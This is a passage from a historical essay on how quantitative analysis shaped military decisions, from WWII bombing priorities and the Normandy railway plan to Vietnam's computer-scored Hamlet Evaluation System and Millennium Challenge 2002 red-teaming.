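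Sir Henry Tizard, who had overseen the development of Britain's radar defences, disputed the figures and warned that they could lead the War Cabinet to the wrong decision. Blackett thought the estimate was about six times too high. The estimate assumed that half of the bombs would hit a town, which was one reason to doubt it. In August 1941 an analysis of photographs taken by bomber crews had found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

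The inference from lost homes to lost morale was weaker still. Cherwell cited signs of strain in Hull, but Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists who led a survey of Hull and Birmingham, found no evidence of panic in either city.

Tizard's objection was narrower than later accounts of the quarrel suggest. In a letter to Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, he accepted the bombing policy but wrote that it could succeed only on a much larger scale. In a minute to Cherwell of 20 April 1942, he added that bombing could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. If he was right, Britain needed its convoys to get through for at least another year before bombing could win the war. Cherwell replied on 22 April that even on Tizard's low figures an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany, which left open whether the catastrophe would come soon enough.

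The Air Staff had already checked Cherwell's total. In a minute of 2 April 1942, J. W. Baker compared it with an estimate by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF officer, and found only slight differences. He agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage. Agreement about the tonnage did not show that crews could find the towns or that the inhabitants would give up.

After the war the British Bombing Survey Unit estimated that the raids of 1942 had reduced German war production by 0.5 per cent. Cherwell had forecast the effect of a much larger force, so this figure is not quite a fair test of his forecast. The raids also kept German guns and fighters at home, although Tizard had argued that a far smaller offensive would do that equally well.

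### How long the transfer took

The British had recognised the problem of the air gap by the end of 1941. Nine Liberators with the range to cover it had entered service with Coastal Command that September. In February 1942 A. V. Alexander, the minister responsible for the Navy, asked for nine squadrons of heavy bombers, taken from Bomber Command if necessary. The Air Staff refused. On 1 April the Cabinet's Defence Committee gave Coastal Command eight of the 22 Liberators the RAF was expecting, enough only to replace losses in its one Liberator squadron.

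In May Alexander asked to borrow two squadrons. Churchill forwarded the request to Air Marshal Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command. Harris said he needed the aircraft, and Churchill turned Alexander down. Harris had once commanded a flying-boat squadron and thought the work a waste of time. He compared naval flying to "looking for needles in a haystack" and wanted to bomb the source of German sea power instead. In June Cherwell suggested that Coastal Command should get more sorties out of the aircraft it had. Coastal Command improved its maintenance, but most of those aircraft could not reach the gap however often they flew.

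The Americans were another obstacle, because the US Army Air Forces wanted their heavy bombers used for bombing. Air Chief Marshal Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, warned Churchill that the Americans might reduce deliveries if the British flew Liberators over the sea. Coastal Command also made what Goette calls a crucial mistake. Between July and September it received 32 Liberators, equipped them for less than their full range and sent them to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. This shows that Bomber Command was not alone in wanting to attack the enemy rather than guard convoys.

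On 24 October 1942 Churchill wrote that the bomber offensive should still have first place. Early in November he saw that U-boats had sunk 94 ships in October, totalling 619,417 tons. He convened and chaired the Cabinet Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee, which could overrule any ministry. The head of Coastal Command, Air Chief Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, told the committee that he could close the gap with 40 Liberators. On 12 November the committee decided to withdraw 33 Liberators from the Bay of Biscay and convert them, and on 18 November it placed the defence of shipping above the bomber offensive.

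The aircraft took much longer to arrive. The committee had ordered conversions at a rate of three a week, but by 5 February 1943 only two of the 33 were flying operations. U-boats sank 97 ships in the first twenty days of March. President Franklin Roosevelt asked how many long-range aircraft had been covering the route and threatened to intervene if his air force would not release any. At the end of March Coastal Command had 34 suitable Liberators, 20 of them ready to fly, and by the end of April it had enough.

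Blackett's paper came eleven weeks after the committee had changed the priority. The October losses had done more than any calculation to change Churchill's mind. The paper mattered later, when the RAF had to decide how many aircraft to commit. Critics dismissed it as "slide rule strategy", and Blackett complained that Whitehall had "an allergy to arithmetic". Harris, who gave no figures, replied that with so many U-boats at sea, more aircraft could prevent only what seemed to him a negligible share of their successes. MacKay answers that the number of U-boats hardly mattered while some convoys still had no air cover, because U-boats found it hard to operate under aircraft. Goette credits Blackett's reports with convincing Portal, who decided to convert all ninety new Liberators the RAF was expecting.

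Captain Stephen Roskill, the Navy's official historian, thought that if Britain had lost the Atlantic in early 1943, historians would have blamed the lack of two more squadrons. Goette argues that the crisis "could and should have been avoided". No inquiry like those into Pearl Harbor followed. The prime minister had chosen between the two commands, and he answered to Parliament for the whole war rather than for the allocation of a few dozen aircraft.

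### Railways or oil

The success of Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy, depended on whether the Allies could bring in troops by sea faster than the Germans could by road and rail. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, wanted to use the heavy bombers to slow the Germans down. Pogue records in *SHAEF's Air Problems, January-June 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, that Eisenhower was ready to ask to be relieved of his command if he did not get authority over the bombers.

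Zuckerman, a zoologist who had become an expert on the effects of bombing, devised the plan to attack railways. He later wrote in The New York Review of Books that he based it mainly on what he had learned in the Mediterranean, where the Allies had bombed six rail centres between Naples and Palermo. To wear down the whole network, he recommended about ninety days of attacks on the yards and workshops where railways sorted, serviced and repaired trains. Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, the invasion's air commander, presented the plan in January 1944, and Tedder, by then Eisenhower's deputy, became its strongest advocate.

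Lieutenant General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, preferred to attack oil. His advisers included the Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group of mostly economists at the American embassy in London. *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, a memoir by Rostow, a member of the unit, describes how they chose targets. They looked for the smallest number of targets whose loss would do the most to weaken German forces in battle. For each set of targets, they asked how large the effect would be, how soon it would reach the front and how long it would last. They also allowed for how the Germans could reduce the effect by using up stocks or diverting civilian supplies.

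The US Air Force's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (Craven and Cate, 1951), gives most of the figures on both sides.

| | Railway plan | Oil plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the analysts measured | Railway capacity and the bombs needed to wreck rail centres | German fuel production and the bombs needed to reduce it |
| Targets | 33 rail centres at first, later 101 | 14 plants making 80% of Germany's synthetic petroleum, plus refineries in Romania and elsewhere |
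| Period | About 90 days, ending at the invasion | Six months |
| Forecast | Too few trains to reinforce Normandy quickly | Half of Germany's gasoline supply gone |
| Effort | 45,000 tons of bombs | 25 days of clear weather, divided between bombers in England and Italy |

The most important factual dispute was about spare railway capacity. Leigh-Mallory's staff estimated that German military traffic took up two-thirds of the capacity of western Europe's railways. A committee made up mainly of British railway experts put it at one-fifth in France. If the Germans gave their own trains absolute priority, bombing would not affect those trains until it had destroyed all the capacity they didn't need. That meant destroying a third of total capacity on the staff's estimate and four-fifths on the committee's, which the experts thought would require bombing some 500 rail centres. The postwar estimate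 was that military traffic took up one-third of capacity, which implies that the Allies would have had to destroy two-thirds.

Zuckerman's opponents also proposed cutting the lines and bridges into Normandy shortly before the landings. Leigh-Mallory thought this depended too much on a few days of good weather and feared it would reveal where the invasion was coming. Zuckerman estimated that each bridge would need 1,200 tons of bombs, while the economists thought less than a third of that would be enough.

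### The meeting of 25 March 1944

Portal chaired a meeting of the commanders on 25 March to hear both cases. Tedder asked that attacks on the German air force keep first priority and that railways come second. He admitted that some trains would still get through. Spaatz argued that oil attacks would have decisive effects within six months, while the railway plan could not be decisive within any measurable time. He added that German fighters would defend oil plants but not railway yards, so attacking oil would give the Allies a chance to shoot them down before the invasion.

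Eisenhower expected the first five or six weeks ashore to be the most critical. He said that, without a better alternative, the planners needed to show only "some reduction of German transportation, however small". He chose the railway plan, and Craven and Cate date his official decision to the following day.

This rule made the accuracy of the forecasts much less important. D-Day was a little over ten weeks away, and Spaatz's six months would end in late September. Even if Zuckerman had been far too optimistic about railways, bombing them would still have helped Eisenhower more in June than an oil shortage that came in September. With a horizon of a year, the same forecasts would have favoured oil. Neither group of analysts could show which horizon was right. Eisenhower took his from his orders, which were to land an army in France and keep it there. His choice was also a judgment about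 risk, because a fuel shortage in the autumn would not help an army already thrown back into the sea in June.

Spaatz accepted the attacks on French railways but kept arguing for attacks on oil. In a letter to Eisenhower of 31 March, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *General Carl Spaatz Recommends Strategic Bombing Priorities to Eisenhower*, he argued that bombing railways inside Germany would have limited effects that were hard to measure. On 5 April American bombers attacked the Romanian refineries at Ploesti. This did not break orders because each refinery had a small railway yard beside it. According to Rostow, Spaatz then threatened to resign, and Eisenhower allowed him two days of good weather for oil targets. After the first large attack from England, on 12 May, decoded German messages showed such alarm that Tedder agreed to continue the oil attacks.

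German production of aviation fuel fell from 180,000 tons in March to 10,000 in September, a much larger drop than the 50 per cent Spaatz had forecast for gasoline, but most of the benefit came after the period Eisenhower cared about. Rostow thinks the March decision wasted almost two valuable months. He was on the losing side, though, and Craven and Cate say only that the railway plan "perhaps" delayed the oil campaign. Spaatz was right about the fighters, however. An attack on oil did offer some help before D-Day, and Eisenhower gave that too little weight when he chose between early and late effects.

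### French lives and the limit of 10,000

Most of the rail centres were in French and Belgian towns. Britain's Ministry of Home Security forecast that the plan would cause 80,000 to 160,000 civilian casualties, a quarter of them possibly deaths. On 3 April the War Cabinet took "a grave and on the whole an adverse view" of the plan, and Churchill wrote to Eisenhower the same day. Eisenhower replied that the Allies had agreed to the invasion partly because they expected their air power to make it feasible. He wrote that the French were "now slaves" and that nobody had a greater interest in the invasion's success.

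Ministers asked for an alternative that would kill no more than 100 people per target. Eisenhower answered that bombing the suggested substitutes, troop concentrations and supply dumps, would probably kill four French people for every German. Around the end of April, Churchill reluctantly approved the original bombing plan, provided that casualties in occupied countries did not exceed 10,000.

Churchill's limit worked differently from the value weights in the battery case and those that modern planners use to decide which sites air defences protect. With a weight, every life lost counts against the plan, whereas under his limit casualties made no difference to the choice until they passed 10,000, at which point the plan was ruled out. The figure of 10,000 did not come from a calculation. It was an eighth of the lowest casualty forecast, or half the lowest forecast of deaths if Churchill meant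 deaths alone. Anyone who believed the ministry's forecast should therefore have expected the plan to break the limit.

The forecast covered only the French lives that the railway plan would take. In Pogue's account, nobody estimated how many soldiers the plan would save or how much it would improve the landing's chances. Such estimates would have let the Allies compare the plan's military benefit with the French deaths. They would still have had to decide whether the benefit justified the deaths, and who had the right to make that judgment.

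The French Committee of National Liberation asked for a say in the choice of targets, and in May General Pierre Koenig, who led the French forces in Britain, began consulting Tedder. Eisenhower's chief of staff was surprised to find Koenig more cold-blooded than the Americans. "We would take twice the anticipated loss to be rid of the Germans," Koenig said. He had a better claim to speak for the French than Churchill or Eisenhower did, but the people living beside the railway yards had no part in the decision.

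Churchill was still unhappy and wrote to Roosevelt on 7 May. Roosevelt replied on 11 May that he regretted the loss of civilian lives but would not impose restrictions from a distance if the commanders thought they might endanger the invasion or lead to more Allied soldiers' deaths. He could have decided himself how much weight to give French lives, but he left that decision to Eisenhower. A week before D-Day, Churchill was still complaining to Tedder: "I am afraid you are piling up an awful load of hate."

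Craven and Cate put the eventual toll at 10,000 casualties, far below the forecast. Other historians have estimated about 12,000 French and Belgian deaths before D-Day, which would exceed Churchill's limit however it is interpreted. Pogue found no evidence that the raids sharply increased pro-German feeling.

### What the bombing achieved

By D-Day the Allies had dropped 71,000 tons of bombs on rail centres, 4,400 on bridges and 800 on open lines. Railway traffic in France, measured against a January and February average of 100, fell from 69 on 19 May to 38 on 9 June and 23 by mid-July. The German commanders agreed that air attack had ruined their plans for a counter-offensive, but disagreed about which attacks had contributed most.

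Historians have disagreed too, largely because the Allies attacked yards and bridges in the same weeks. On 7 May fewer than 50 fighter-bombers attacked six bridges over the Seine as an experiment. They badly damaged three, and a fourth, at Vernon, fell into the river after six aircraft attacked it with two 1,000-pound bombs each. Zuckerman had estimated that destroying a bridge would take 1,200 tons of bombs, and these aircraft carried about six. Rostow concedes that luck played a part and that the evidence was "not quite statistically reputable", but it persuaded Tedder. From 26 May no trains could cross the Seine north of Paris.

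The official histories disagree about the railway plan. Gordon Harrison, who wrote the US Army's volume on the invasion and drew heavily on German records, strongly supports it. Craven and Cate lean towards Spaatz's view, but Pogue notes that they did not use some of the German records that Harrison did. The steepest fall in traffic came after the attacks on bridges had begun, so it is not evidence that the rail yards were the right target. Bridges received less than 6 per cent of the bombs. Eisenhower's decision to put the landing first looks sound, but the analysts' estimates probably led him to direct too much of the effort at yards.

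### Leigh-Mallory's forecast and Eisenhower's note

In the last week of May, Leigh-Mallory brought Eisenhower another forecast. Two American airborne divisions were to land by parachute and glider behind Utah Beach, the westernmost landing area, and intelligence had reported more German troops nearby. Leigh-Mallory expected to lose about half of the paratroops and 70 per cent of the gliders. He asked Eisenhower to cancel the operation.

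In his memoirs Eisenhower wrote that he told Leigh-Mallory to put the advice in a letter, which would protect Leigh-Mallory if the advice proved right. He then went to his tent alone. "Professional advice and counsel could do no more," he recalled. The forecast was one experienced officer's judgment, and losses in earlier operations in Sicily and Italy had been lower than it predicted, but Eisenhower could not be sure that it was wrong. Cancelling the airborne landing could also lead to losses. The troops at Utah had to leave the beach along a few causeways across flooded ground, and the Germans could trap them there if the airborne divisions did not seize the far ends. Cancelling would probably have meant giving up Utah as well, and Eisenhower thought the invasion needed it. He told Leigh-Mallory that the operation would go ahead.

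On the night of 5 June more than 800 aircraft carried about 13,000 American paratroops to Normandy, and the Germans shot down about 20 of the aircraft. The two divisions reported roughly 2,500 men killed, wounded or missing on D-Day, about 15 per cent of those who landed by parachute and glider. Many of the missing later rejoined their units. Leigh-Mallory was right to expect trouble, because the drops scattered men over miles of countryside, and at nightfall neither divisional commander controlled even half of his troops. But he had greatly overestimated the losses, and he apologised to Eisenhower for adding to his worries.

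On 5 June, after giving the final order for the invasion, Eisenhower wrote a short statement to release if it failed, which he misdated 5 July. He wrote that the landings had not gained a satisfactory foothold and that he had based his decision to attack on the best information available. He praised the troops, the air forces and the Navy, and ended with "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." He had first written "the troops have been withdrawn", but crossed that out and wrote "I have withdrawn the troops".

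## Vietnam: the computer index of village security

Eisenhower heard two rival cases before he chose between bombing railways and oil. In South Vietnam a quarter of a century later, officers who planned air strikes had a security score for each hamlet, a small settlement within a village. A computer calculated the score from American advisers' answers to 169 questions. Hamlets that just missed a better score received more bombs than hamlets that just reached it, although conditions in the two groups had been much the same and nobody had decided that the first group mattered more.

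The United States was fighting to keep a non-communist government in power in South Vietnam. Its opponents were North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. "Pacification" was the official word for bringing the rural population under the government's control.

### Systems analysis at the Pentagon

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company in 1961 to become secretary of defence. He set up a new budgeting system and a Systems Analysis Office (Hanley, 2017, *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*). The budgeting system tied spending to military missions, so that analysts could compare programmes that did the same job and ask how much was enough. McNamara's staff wanted to base large decisions on explicit criteria and open data instead of bargains among the armed services.

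Wartime operational research had helped commanders use the forces they had, while systems analysts mostly helped officials decide which forces to buy. Hanley considers the office's founding principles well intentioned but says rivalries and budget deadlines kept the Pentagon from ever fully following them.

An analyst comparing two bombers could usually take their purpose as given. Deciding what to measure was much harder in a war against insurgents, where captured ground was a poor guide to who was winning. McNamara's department set up several data systems to track the war's progress, including one that graded hamlets.

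The hamlet index was real, and it never predicted victory. A popular story about a different computer prediction makes the Pentagon's faith in computers sound sillier than it was. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) repeats the story. In it, officials in 1967 entered the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and guns into a computer, asked when they would win in Vietnam and went home for the weekend. On Monday they found a card that read "You won in 1965." Gallitelli calls the story apocryphal.

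### How advisers graded the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Each month, the American officer advising a district's South Vietnamese chief used a form to grade every hamlet in the district from A (best) to E on 18 indicators. These covered the Viet Cong's military and political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health, education and the economy. The adviser also filled in a list of problems such as corruption and refugees. Staff at the provincial headquarters reviewed the forms and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

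The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research firm, to test how reliable these grades were. The firm's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports that advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month filling in the form, though one took 45 minutes and another 40 hours. An adviser with 40 hamlets had 720 letters to enter, which at the average time left about a minute for each, and many advisers had more than 40 hamlets. The system covered at least 12,000 hamlets, judging by the size of a later research sample.

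Advisers also misread the instructions. The full guidance allowed a good health grade for a hamlet within reach of a permanent government clinic, but the worksheet listed only visits by medical teams, so some advisers thought they had to give an E to hamlets with a good clinic five kilometres away. Others complained that many parts of the United States would not easily earn an A for development.

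### What the first validation study found

Pool and colleagues sent teams to 40 districts in 1967. Students from Saigon questioned 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers converted the answers into grades. They then calculated the correlation between these grades and the advisers' grades, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together exactly and 0 that they were unrelated.

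| Source of the comparison grades | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |

Advisers' overall grades came within one letter of the residents' in 69 per cent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced that level of agreement in 67 per cent. Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound" for areas ranging from the whole country down to a district. They thought it reasonably reliable on security trends, but not reliable enough to trust on a particular indicator in a particular hamlet.

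The verdict on security seems fair but a little generous. A correlation of 0.53 means that the two sets of grades share just over a quarter of their variation. Some of the disagreement must have come from the comparison grades, which were also rough, and errors in individual hamlets partly cancel out in a district average. But the interviewers could not safely enter hamlets graded E or under Viet Cong control, so the study could not check the advisers' information about the places where the war was going worst.

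Knowing the language seems to have made a difference. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese agreed with the analysts in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for advisers who knew none. When an adviser and the analysts disagreed, the adviser was nearly always more optimistic.

The researchers found no evidence that advisers were raising grades to please their superiors. Provincial staff denied judging advisers by their hamlets' progress. Only one adviser in 40 said his superior's likely reaction affected his grades, and two said a district chief had pressed them to change some. But these were the officers' own accounts, and few commanders paid much attention to the index in 1967. Pool and colleagues warned that this could change as the scores became more prominent, and urged the Army to keep the scores out of officers' performance reports.

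David Donovan, a veteran, later claimed in a memoir that advisers inflated their answers over time to feign progress. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall in the later years of the index, which they studied. That is reassuring, but advisers could still have inflated the scores if real conditions were getting worse faster than the scores showed.

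### The computer takes over the grading

Two studies in 1968 found that advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. Under the revised system, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly, but no longer chose the grade. During a pilot in 1969, the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them. Military planners began to receive the results in 1970.

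The firm sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer estimated the hamlet's security using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

1. It began by treating five security classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. For each answer, it multiplied the probability of every class by the chance that a hamlet of that class would give that answer. It then rescaled the results so that they added up to 1.
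3. It gave A five points, B four, and so on down to one for E, and worked out the average, with each class counting in proportion to its probability.
4. It rounded that average to the nearest whole number.
5. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall score. For two scores, it took their average and rounded down.

In an example with invented questions and probabilities, a group has only two questions. The adviser reports that the Viet Cong did not attack the hamlet this quarter and that the hamlet chief slept there every night.

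| Class | Points | Chance of "no attack" | Chance of "chief slept there" | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 61.2% |
| B | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 28.7% |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 7.7% |
| D | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 1.9% |
| E | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The average comes to 4.48, which rounds to 4. If a second group of questions gives the hamlet 4.7, that rounds to 5. The average of 4 and 5 is 4.5, which the computer rounds down to 4, so the hamlet gets a B. If the designers had set the chance that the chief of a very secure hamlet sleeps there at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the first average would be just above 4.5 and round to 5, and the hamlet would get an A.

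Small differences of this kind mattered because the real probabilities were partly guesswork. Dell and Querubin found memos about a survey in which field officers were told they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor" and asked for the probabilities in one group. Their answers varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest.

The rules for combining scores also reflected value judgments. Rounding down makes sense if the worst mistake is to call a dangerous hamlet safe. But once a lower score made an air strike more likely, rounding down put the hamlet's residents at greater risk. The US National Archives (NARA) holds separate 1970 and 1971 versions of the system's data files. Between those years, officials changed the combination rules to give economic questions less influence, so identical answers about a hamlet could have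 produced different scores.

### How the scores affected the bombing

At first the index had little influence. In 1967 the regional commands, known as corps, usually had a major or captain read it for briefing material. Some staff thought it too complicated, and others distrusted the ratings or disliked computer reports altogether. Pool and colleagues wanted commanders to use it more, including to pick priority areas for military operations, but said it was not yet good enough for planning hamlet by hamlet.

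The Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began in 1968 after the Tet Offensive, did use the grades of individual hamlets. Its aim was to drive the Viet Cong out of hamlets graded D or E. Leaders had openly decided to put those hamlets first, and they used the index to locate them.

The index's role in air strikes was harder to see. Corps commanders planned most strikes in advance, against a fixed quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a flight, but they shortened the procedure as the air war grew. They considered hamlet security along with the positions of friendly troops, enemy movements and the aims for the region.

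To isolate the effect of the score, Dell and Querubin recalculated the decimals that the computer had rounded away, then compared hamlets just below a cutoff with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been similar before scoring, including in how often they had come under fire. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher just below the cutoff, compared with an average of 28 per cent. There was no such difference during the 1969 pilot, when planners did not see the scores. The score made no detectable difference to ground operations, naval attacks or the placement of development aid teams.

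This is good evidence that the score itself changed where bombs fell, because the planners could not know which hamlets were borderline. The effect appears limited, though, since most hamlets that came under fire would have done so anyway. The comparison also does not show whether the score affected targets on which planners had detailed intelligence.

The strikes lowered later scores. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average level made a hamlet 19 percentage points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups. Over the rest of the American war, the same change made the presence of a local guerrilla squad 27 percentage points more likely. The worse conditions were reflected in the next quarter's score, which made further bombing more likely. A planner who looked only at the new score might not have realised that earlier bombing had helped make the hamlet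 insecure.

### The body count

The Army's leaders hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong lost more people to death and desertion than they could recruit. The number of enemy dead therefore seemed a natural measure of progress, and the body count became one of the Army's main statistics.

The body count was easier to falsify than the hamlet scores, and officers had more reason to falsify it. Units exaggerated enemy losses to satisfy their superiors and often counted dead civilians as insurgents. The body count may also have affected whom soldiers killed. In 1970 the office of the Army's general counsel examined whether pressure for a high count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire. In its internal report, the office found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation.

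General Douglas Kinnard later surveyed generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam. According to Gallitelli, only 2 per cent thought the body count was a good measure of success. Hindsight may have lowered that figure, but the survey suggests that officers kept reporting body counts and competing on them even though few of their generals believed in the measure.

### Did the index displace judgment?

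One view is that numbers replaced judgment. The best evidence for this comes from hamlets near the cutoffs, where a rounding rule led officers to send aircraft to one hamlet more often than to a nearly identical one. The officers could not have known they were doing so. The body count also supports this view, since it rewarded units for killing people whether or not the killing helped to secure a village.

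The opposing view is that leaders settled their policy first and then chose measures to suit it. The services' preferred figures support this view, because they differed even though all three services were fighting the same war under the same secretary of defence. The Army, which relied on firepower, counted enemy dead and ammunition spent. The Air Force counted flights and tons of bombs. The Marines put more effort into protecting villagers and building schools, and they tracked that work.

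Measurement also played little part in the case for bombing. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that a policy of reprisals against North Vietnam would be worth it "even if it fails", because it would help answer the charge that the administration had not done all it could. No hamlet score could have changed that reasoning. When heavy firepower failed to end the war quickly, commanders argued that they had not used enough of it. Politics mattered as well, because sending ground troops was unpopular at home.

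The second view explains far more about the war, because leaders chose to depend on bombing, and without that choice there would have been few bombs for the index to direct. But only the first view explains why one borderline hamlet came under fire more often than another. The index is therefore an awkward case for Denzel's claim that analytic tools never removed the need for accountable choice, because a commander still approved the strikes but nobody had weighed the two hamlets against each other.

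The index also has a reasonable defence. It covered schools, clinics and local government as well as fighting, which made it much broader than the body count. Large changes in the revised score corresponded to real changes in security. Without it, Washington would have relied more on the body count and on officers' impressions, which, unlike the index, had not been tested in a hundred hamlets. Robert Komer, who directed the agency that ran the system, complained in 1970 that people had commented endlessly on the war but analysed it poorly. He thought the job of making full use of the data might be left to academics.

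The original instructions acknowledged the index's limits and told advisers to treat the descriptions of each grade as "suggestive rather than precise". But the revised score reached planners as a single whole number with no margin of error. The historian Gregory Daddis thinks the main fault lay less with the people who collected the data than with those who relied on summary figures without asking what they meant.

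### Who answered for the priorities

The corps commander who approved a strike was formally responsible for it. He could say that a hamlet had a low score, but he could not have explained why. The adviser who had reported the answers could not have explained it either, because the probabilities were secret. The officers who had supplied those probabilities knew nothing about the hamlet, and the consultants had averaged their replies.

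A South Vietnamese official was also supposed to approve attacks on villages suspected of helping the Viet Cong, "whenever possible". According to journalists and American correspondence, these officials often gave permission in advance for a whole region.

No official inquiry seems to have examined how the scores affected the bombing. McNamara left office in 1968, two years before planners began using the revised scores. In his 1995 memoir he wrote that the American war had been "wrong, terribly wrong". Gallitelli notes that critics found the admission late and limited, and thought it played down his personal responsibility. He was writing about the war as a whole, and he had not chosen which hamlets to bomb.

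The evidence survived largely by luck. The computer never saved or printed the scores before rounding, so more than forty years after the bombing, Dell and Querubin needed both the advisers' answers and the probability tables to identify which hamlets had narrowly missed a better score. The tapes with the answers would probably have been destroyed if lawyers had not subpoenaed them for a case involving IBM, whose machines had processed them. Dell and Querubin found the tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington.

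## Red teams: Millennium Challenge 2002 and Israel's devil's advocate office

Officers who planned air strikes in Vietnam saw a security score for each hamlet but no argument against it. Armed forces use red teams to supply such arguments by playing the enemy or challenging the prevailing view. In July 2002, during the Millennium Challenge exercise, a retired Marine general playing the enemy sank much of a simulated American fleet. The organisers then restored most of the ships and restricted what he could do. In September 2023 the head of Israel's devil's advocate office, which challenges intelligence assessments, warned that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. On 7 October Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages.

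### What a red team does

People who argue against an assessment receive it along with the evidence behind it. They list its assumptions, look for facts that contradict them and work out another explanation that fits the evidence, then deliver a paper or a briefing. People who play the enemy control the enemy's forces and make their own moves, with only as much information as the enemy would have. They deliver a record of what happened when they tried to defeat the plan.

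Some officers use "red team" only for people who critique a plan, and call those who play the enemy an "opposing force". Major General Dean Cash, who directed experiments at U.S. Joint Forces Command, insisted on this distinction at a Pentagon briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). One person may do both jobs, as the Marine general did in 2002.

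Both jobs are hard to do in front of superiors. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, describes how Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian chief of staff, dealt with this. On trips with his war college students, he asked the most junior one for a battle plan first. He then tested the agreed plan in a game between two equal teams, reasoning that a plan that beat some of his own best strategists would probably beat an enemy's. When Kaiser Wilhelm II later joined these trips, he announced the plan himself, everyone wanted to be on his team, and his side always won.

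A red team has no authority over the decision it criticises, so the commander can disregard it even when it is right. Its members study the weaknesses of one plan, while the commander has to consider every other use for the same forces. If the red team could veto the plan, it would be setting priorities and would have to answer for the results.

### Van Riper's attack

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August and cost about $250 million. Garamone (2002), in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, reported beforehand that 13,500 people would take part at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, Congress had required the experiment. It was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade.

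Two of the ideas the exercise tested concerned how to choose what to attack. Effects-based operations combined military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to change an enemy's behaviour. Operational net assessment was the analytic tool that supported them. Staff combined intelligence from many agencies into a picture of the enemy as a system, and used it to forecast how the enemy would react to each American move. Cash later regretted that his command had promoted operational net assessment as "a know-all, see-all tool".

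The Millennium Challenge scenario was set in 2007 in a fictional Gulf state where a rogue general controlled half of the country. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, who had retired from the Marines in 1997, played the general and commanded the "Red" forces against the American "Blue" forces. He already distrusted the organisers. In an article for War on the Rocks, Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, describes an exercise the previous year in which Blue destroyed Red's missiles without knowing where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them. Joint Forces Command told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas. Van Riper objected, and someone promised him that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play.

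Van Riper set out what he did in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report to his superiors that the Pentagon released only in 2024. He expected Blue to intercept his radio and telephone calls, so he sent sensitive orders by courier. His control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. He gave subordinates their goals and let them work out the details, which he called being "in command and out of control". On 15 July, Blue's analysts noted that Red crews seemed to be practising simultaneous strikes on a valuable American ship. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft Van Riper planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react.

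Blue had given Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper's two attempts to open talks had failed, more American ships were entering the Gulf, and he knew Washington had announced a policy of pre-emption. He decided to strike first, with missiles and aircraft arriving together. Jones, the journalist who obtained the report, writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. OODA Loop puts the fleet he attacked at 16 ships.

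### Was the loss realistic?

General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, blamed much of the loss on the simulation. Real ships were training off the American coast at the same time, and commercial traffic restricted them to certain lanes. The simulation copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet close to Red's shore. The Navy told Kernan that it would normally fight from over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because the ships had started firing at civilian ships and aircraft.

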